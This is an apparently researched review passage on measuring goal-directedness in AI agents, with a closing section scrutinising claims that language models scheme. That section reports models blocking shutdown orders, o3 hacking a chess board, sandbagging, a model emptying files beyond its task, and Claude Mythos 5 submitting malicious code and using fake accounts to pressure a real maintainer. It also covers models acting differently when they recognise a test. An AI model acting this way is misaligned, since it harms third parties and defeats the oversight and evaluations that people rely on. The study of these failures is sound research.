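- They replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, which shows how much disruption the swap causes by itself.
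- They raised one value, out of 32,768, at a chosen point on one of the maps. The agent often headed for that point.
- They recorded the difference that cheese made to the network's activity, then subtracted it. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the difference, however, did not make it more likely to.
- They made a similar recording for the top right corner. Adding that drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

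The edits controlled the agent only partly. Mini and colleagues report an average probability of 0.647 per step along the direct route to the chosen point when they edited one value, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those averages, the agent would have only a 1.3% or 2.6% chance, respectively, of following a ten-step route without a wrong move. Success varied widely between target points, and those near the agent's usual route to the corner were much easier to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

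The swap rules out the idea that the agent only ever moved up and to the right, because its choices depended on an internal marker for the cheese. But the edits may have made the agent detect cheese at the false location, and a simple rule of approaching whatever looks like cheese would then send it there. To show something closer to a goal in the psychologists' sense, researchers need evidence that the network takes the consequences of its moves into account.

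### Plans in a box-pushing game

Some of that evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by a model-free method, with no built-in model of the game.

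They used probes, small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next enter it from, if it entered at all. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together the predictions formed connected routes, often from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as if the agent had used the time to improve its plan.

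To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

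| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes varied widely, and the 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. Still, the trained probes did much better than the untrained ones in every layer. The agent also finished the puzzle by another route, as one would expect if its routes are means to a goal.

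Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plans in the channels of a similar network without using probes. Editing the channels for box movements produced a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of cases. Editing those for the agent's own movements did so in 53.2%, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The team also stopped the 59 channels that held plans from carrying information from one step to the next, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The gap is not only due to the number of channels, since doing this to 37 randomly chosen plan channels still gave a drop of 41.3%.

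They also saw the network build plans by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When an obstacle blocks a route, a negative signal spreads back from the obstacle and erases the last few steps. The network has therefore learned part of how the game works, including where each move leads. Four other networks, trained separately, showed the same pattern.

This is much better evidence against a simple habit than anything from CoinRun. It bears mainly on one of Heyes and Dickinson's two requirements, a belief about what actions bring about. To test the other, a desire for the outcome, an experimenter could edit the network's internal marker for one target square so that the square no longer counted as a target. If the agent then dropped its plans for that square and made sensible new ones, that would show that its planning depends on the outcome's current value.

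### Newer agents and language models

The simplest remedy is to include situations in training that separate the right goal from the wrong one, but developers may not know what those situations are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using software to find them by looking for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the software keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of the available levels separated the two goals.

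The method did not always work. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score. The method also needs a reward that is still correct in unusual situations and some way to generate those situations.

Success is similarly ambiguous for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If each training scene is paired with only one task, a robot can succeed by looking at the scene and ignoring the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) tested a model that received images but no instructions. In scenes that could call for several tasks, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary model, which must therefore have used the instructions there. In scenes with only one possible task, a high score would not have shown whether the ordinary model used them.

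Barzdukas and colleagues produced an extreme case in a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered correctly when a question carried label A and refused when it carried label B, and Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical, so the model could still answer them, but training had selected Alice, who refuses questions with label B.

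The researchers planted both characters, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Evidence from less artificial training is harder to interpret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly on many others. Such a broad change could come from a new goal, or it could be a change of style or character that isn't directed at any particular outcome.

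As of late 2026, researchers can produce goal misgeneralization on demand in small agents and often prevent it, provided they can generate the right situations. They have no comparable method for language-model agents that carry out long tasks. One candidate is to have a second model grade each step of the agent's reasoning, not only the result. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, points out that the evidence for step-by-step grading comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that the method can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective. In CoinRun's original levels, every step to the right would have passed such a check, because it was also a step towards the coin.

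## Measuring goal-directedness in language-model agents

The experiments on game agents put particular goals in conflict, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Other researchers have looked for a general measure of how far a system pursues a goal. They began with formal definitions for small imaginary worlds and later tested language-model agents, which act in steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next.

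### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is

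0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it goes right

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% if it goes left.

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two figures swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese should go left. It should also go left if the ice stays the same and the cheese moves to the left 90% of the time. A mouse that always goes right does just as well in the original set-up but adapts to neither change. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly. The rock is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

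This is close to the contingency test in animal psychology and has the same weakness. The mouse has to find out about the change, and Kenton and colleagues allow it to do so through repeated trials. A model-free learner that slowly learned to stop going right would therefore count as an agent, even though it would fail a devaluation test.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what is included in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. For the same reason, they generally count the training process of a game-playing network as an agent, but not the finished network, which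 no longer changes.

A language model is harder to classify. Its connections don't change during use either, but if it reads that two buttons have swapped functions, it can switch to the other one. We could describe that as a new policy or as the same policy responding to new text.

### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single choice, they then model a system with that goal as choosing each action with a probability proportional to

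exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the system chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β fits the behaviour best:

score = average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)],

where P is the probability the model gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts exactly that 80%. The score is

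0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted equally well from the cheese's location.

The score depends only on what the system does in one set of circumstances, so a habit can get the maximum score. A mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but zero if the cheese is equally often on either side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

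The score also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it will score at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square will therefore score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

A poor choice of outcome can make the score meaningless. Any system that always responds to a situation the same way can get the maximum score if the outcome is its own action. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

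A later paper, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), fits a utility function to a model's choices and separately estimates the model's tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action. This should keep simple repetition from being mistaken for a preference, but a habitual response to a particular situation still could be.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid the heavy computation that such definitions require. They reasoned that a system trained on sparse rewards, which come only in a few situations, has to look further ahead. For language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using the error on either one random token per answer or every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity. It also worked on models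 trained with a second set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per answer between the two kinds. The classifier could therefore detect how a model had been trained, but the experiment did not test whether the sparsely trained copies pursued goals any more than the others did.

### Unable, or not trying?

A low success rate has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that the system lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured abilities separately and asked how fully models used them. Their score is

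(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The models worked with three to five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. They typed commands to do things such as measure a block or stack it on another. Measurements had a random error of about 10%, and the models were told they could measure a block several times.

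| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Arrange blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Build the two towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
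| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues calculated how well each model would do in Information Gathering if it fully used its abilities. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the real heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

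Suppose two models both build towers that average 16.5 centimetres, while random pairs of blocks average 15. The first model's estimates are so poor that 16.5 is the best it could be expected to reach, so it scores 1.5/1.5 = 1. The second estimates well enough to reach 17, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75, even though the two models would have the same plain success rate.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

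The scores also differed from the success rates in practice. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, yet did no better than the others on the full task.

The team tested whether encouragement would help by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. On the Information Gathering task, the model built better towers with the encouraging prompt and worse ones with the discouraging prompt, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it did much worse than its measuring ability should have allowed. The team tried these prompts on only one model and one task, so the result may not hold for others.

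The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the separate tests. If a model also makes little effort on those, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, which occasionally happened with the smaller models. If some of those runs failed for lack of persistence, excluding them would also make the model's score too high.

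The control distinguishes unused ability from missing ability, but it doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a goal or following a routine. A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers often train models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of height. A model with a fixed routine of measuring every block ten times could also get a high score without having the goal of building a tall tower.

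### A map inside the model

An agent could also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested for this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to reach a goal square in a grid, which it saw in full as text. The researchers used 300 grids that were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to maze-like. They compared each move with the shortest routes to the goal.

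The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which counts against a simple preference for one direction. It was less reliable when a grid contained a key. The agent always succeeded if the key opened a door on the way to the goal, but when there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

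The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity before it began to reason. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. The resulting map was blurry and often missing walls, but it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers could use this map to check whether a mistaken move would have been right if the map had been accurate.

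| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of mistakes made sense on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a mistake can also make sense on a wrong map by chance. In an open grid with the goal diagonal from the agent, two of the four moves are optimal, so any given mistake would make sense half the time on a map that put the goal in a random corner. In a maze, where usually only one move is optimal, the rate would be about a quarter. The figures in the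 table are above these rough benchmarks, but a fairer comparison would use maps decoded from other moments or other grids.

The team also allowed up to ten possible positions each for the agent and the goal. The maps then accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. This result is hard to interpret because, with so many possible positions, almost any move would be optimal for one of them.

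In several places, the agent's behaviour did not match the decoded information. Its moves usually fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so it must have used information that the probes missed. Once the agent had reasoned and was about to act, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the grid with information about what to do next.

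Longer plans were much harder to find. The best probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in a straight line and a probe could learn that pattern without finding a plan.

The most serious disagreement came when the researchers tried to change the agent's behaviour by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Editing a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had read the map had no effect. The edits worked only when they covered every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the answer. The maze and Sokoban agents provided stronger evidence, because edits to their internal markers and plans did redirect them.

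### Is the goal only in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize the philosophy behind MacDermott and colleagues' score. Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. But attributing several different goals may predict it equally well. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can always describe a goal more specifically, and that there is no general way to decide how specific the description should be.

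They also describe cases where the score depends on how we set up the problem. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, moving at random has the same result as deliberately seeking black holes. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable.

The researchers argue that examining a system's internal mechanisms does not solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

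MacDermott and colleagues can answer the black-hole case. Their score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect, so a mouse that cannot avoid the black hole scores zero. They interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the goal is absent, so the mouse's score doesn't show whether it has the goal.

A better reply to the main objection is that rival descriptions of a goal often predict different behaviour in new situations. We can test them by offering the mouse a different cheese or feeding it first. Kenton and colleagues' definition uses such changes. An observer chooses which change to make and what to count as the system, but not whether the mouse then turns left. Some descriptions will still fit the results equally well after any finite set of tests, as rival theories do in other sciences.

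The experiment with 1,000 networks also does not fully support the conclusion Rajcic and Søgaard draw from it. It shows only that their classifiers could not find a code for the task shared by many networks. Researchers can still find how a particular network represents a target and test the finding by editing that representation, as they did with the maze agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose watching agents in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. But someone still has to decide what counts as persistence, so simulations also depend on the observer's judgment. The objection is a good reason not to treat a score of 0.19 as the amount of goal in a mouse, but it is weaker against tests that change the situation and check a prediction.

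### Twin models and a contingency test

Identical copies of a language model allow a very clean version of the yoked experiment. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in a two-turn game with two buttons, A and B. The model had already learned to answer B and then A. One copy in each pair continued to receive a reward 90% of the time after that sequence and 10% after any other. The other copy got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also received a small penalty for starting with B.

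Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The yoked copies gave it in 634 and mostly answered A twice, which avoided the penalty. So the behaviour depended on the contingency between answers and rewards. But each yoked copy played 512 games while its weights kept changing, so, like the mice that received free food, it had plenty of time to unlearn the old response. The training algorithm would produce that result even if the model had no knowledge of what its answers caused.

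Schulz mainly wanted to know how the copies would do on a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy that had control in the first game learned the new task faster than the yoked copy. The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards in the first game, so having control had helped and lacking it had done little harm. Church's objection does not apply here because the two copies in each pair were identical at the start.

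However, the copies had practised different answers, which could explain much of the advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed the answers in advance, so that both copies in a pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, and differed only in how the rewards were linked to the answers. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards followed a rule again learned a new task faster.

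This is strong evidence that contingency during training can affect a model in ways its current answers do not reveal, but it is not evidence of a goal. Unlike scattered rewards, rewards that always follow the same answer push the weights in a consistent direction. Schulz leaves open whether that consistency is enough to explain the result.

### Do models work for what they prefer?

As of December 2026, no preprint appears to report a completed devaluation test on a language model. The closest evidence comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which varies an outcome's value in a different way. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of those held out.

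They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. A panel of other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against one ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
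| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, even though the second row shows that they could have done better and that the judges would have noticed. The last row shows that the models did respond to some consequences, but a harmful cause may simply have triggered a reluctance that developers had trained into them.

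Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model elsewhere. That seems right, but the rats in the spoiled-food experiment had earned and eaten the food before it became unpleasant, whereas the models had only read about a prize and may not have treated it as real. Equal effort could therefore mean that the preferences did not motivate the models, or that the models did not expect their work to bring about the outcome.

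Persistence is also hard to interpret. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to send money with a payment tool that always failed. When the model could choose the recipient, 68% of one model's runs lasted until the 300-turn limit. That could be determination, or the model could have been stuck, since Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes keep repeating the same output. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the payment pointless partway through, for example by reporting that the recipient had already been paid.

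Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out how a proper devaluation test could work:

1. Use rewards to train an agent to give certain responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
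3. Test the agent without feedback, as in the experiment with rats.
4. Check whether it still knows which response earns which outcome.

Devaluation experiments on language models need a further control that experiments on rats do not. The text a model learned from may describe such experiments, and the model could produce the expected result from that knowledge. Schulz and Scheuber propose giving a written account of the training to a copy of the model that has not had it, then testing the copy in the same way. If the copy also stops responding for the devalued outcome, the result does not show that training gave the model a goal. If the copy keeps responding, the experimenters still have to show that it can use such an account on some other task.

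*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes rewarding and punishing a model's moves in a maze by adding a signal directly to its internal activity, instead of giving written feedback. Researchers would then switch the signal off to see whether the model still moved to the rewarded squares, and later reverse which squares were rewarded. Success would show that the model had learned from the signal and could relearn. To test for a goal, researchers would also have to devalue the signal outside the maze.

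## Claims that AI models scheme, and the controls they need

Some researchers claim that language models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers would not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the evidence is too weak to support strong claims either way. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

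### Washoe and Nim

Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised from infancy, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language in her first few years of training. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new ones. But she may have named the water and the bird separately. The researchers never estimated how often her signs would make sensible pairs by chance.

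Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. Videos showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Nim may well have had a goal, but an animal could produce the same signs without grammar if it had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived.

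Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Some studies with plenty of data lack the right control. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers when correct ones might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, but any model that follows instructions would do the same. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating, but the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and those may just have been bad moves.

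Models told to finish a set of problems sometimes block an order to shut down, which looks like self-preservation. A useful control would change the story but keep the conflict between instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare the shutdown case with a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If models ignored the second message equally often in both cases, conflicting instructions would be enough to explain the result. If they ignored the shutdown order more often, researchers would have to explain what was special about shutdown.

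Summerfield and colleagues are less convincing when they compare a model to an actor, whose violence on stage is little evidence of the actor's own character. An agent with access to real tools can cause harm whatever role it is playing.

### Worrying without a hidden goal

An AI model's behaviour can be a concern even if the model has no hidden goal. In April 2026 Anthropic described early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview that broke rules to finish tasks. In one case the user had forgotten to provide a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was attempting the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* accepts this explanation but still treats the behaviour as an alignment failure.

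A single example can also show that a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a team that offered its example of deception only as an existence proof and did not claim to show how common such behaviour is. That defence is reasonable as long as nobody later cites the example as evidence that the behaviour is common.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six companies. It distinguished harmful compliance, where a user asks for something harmful, from agentic misalignment, where the model acts on its own motives. This distinction partly answers the objection that the models were only following instructions. But the researchers were looking for failures, so their results are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use.

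### An attack that nobody had planned

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, went beyond the limits of the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

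Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company considered it about as serious as an earlier incident in its own testing. Anthropic thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because the model had tried permitted methods first.

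Nobody designed this scenario to tempt a model into attacking a stranger, so it avoids one of Summerfield and colleagues' main objections. However, the model had been told to attack something, and AISI acknowledged that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). The evidence is also anecdotal, since it comes from a single run.

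During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". The most innocent explanation is that this was an honest mistake. In the separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, such a mistake would have been easy to make, because testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a misconfiguration had then connected it to the real internet.

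### Replaying the run with different facts

An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can take in at once. Software then replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this process to restart the model just before it submitted the malicious code:

1. Produce a summary of the run up to that point.
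2. Add up to 16 pieces of information, chosen at random, which suggest or state that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the test and that the model is on the real internet.
3. Either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, or ask it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone. These replays changed the input and let the model respond, whereas the replay controls for rat neurons delivered the same input again.

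With about four additions, Mythos 5's output began to describe the attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not, but the model attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

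### Mistake, motive or momentum

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a simulation, it should have attacked less as evidence mounted that the maintainer was real. It didn't, so that mistake explains the attacks at most in part. The model also doesn't seem to have been determined to harm someone, since an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call motivated reasoning: the model tends to argue for whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use these assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers counted how often the models' answers used 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every instance they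 found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change.

The bad arguments all supported the same conclusion, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so any argument that they weren't had to contain a mistake, while a model could reach the truth by good arguments. A fairer test would include cases where the target really is part of the exercise. If the model argued just as badly in those cases that the target was real, it would simply be bad at this kind of judgement.

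A version of the devaluation test would be even more informative. Just before the attack, the researchers could tell the model that it had already retrieved the protected data and completed the task. If its bad arguments serve the task, both the arguments and the attacks should become rarer once attacking no longer helps. If the model attacked anyway, its behavior would look more like a habit.

The model may also have been continuing a plan without reasoning about it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The edited summary also gave the model a plan already well under way. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the findings, models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

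This resembles the rats that keep pressing a lever for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Their refusal shows they have learned that the food is bad, just as the model's answer shows it can work out that the attack is harmful, but in both cases the knowledge doesn't change the action. The parallel is imperfect because pressing the lever produces the pellet, which used to be worth having, whereas harm to the maintainer was only a side effect of the model's plan. Asking the question may also have prompted the model to think about harm for the first time. Researchers could test this by asking the question and then letting the model continue the task with its own answer in view.

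### The same behaviour in a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a permitted target, and the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. They also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in the other runs |
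|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

So the behaviour appeared in models from more than one company. The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things, because GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

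### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a culture of neurons, a language model might notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which can distort results in either direction. If it recognises that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid where real people could get hurt, so the test exaggerates the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it recognises that researchers are checking its conduct, and the test then understates the danger.

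Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, though when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified it in 45% of cases. Anthropic's later models were much more aware of being tested. They also attacked far less, and it is hard to know whether one explains the other. For example, imagine a model that never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises a share q of the tests, its measured attack rate is

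0.60 × (1 − q).

The rate falls from 58.8% when q is 2% to 1.2% when q is 98%. The model would appear to have become almost harmless, even though its behavior outside tests had not changed.

Real models are unlikely to be this simple. The two organisations that studied the incident interpret the improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training rather than to test recognition. UK AISI had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the test.

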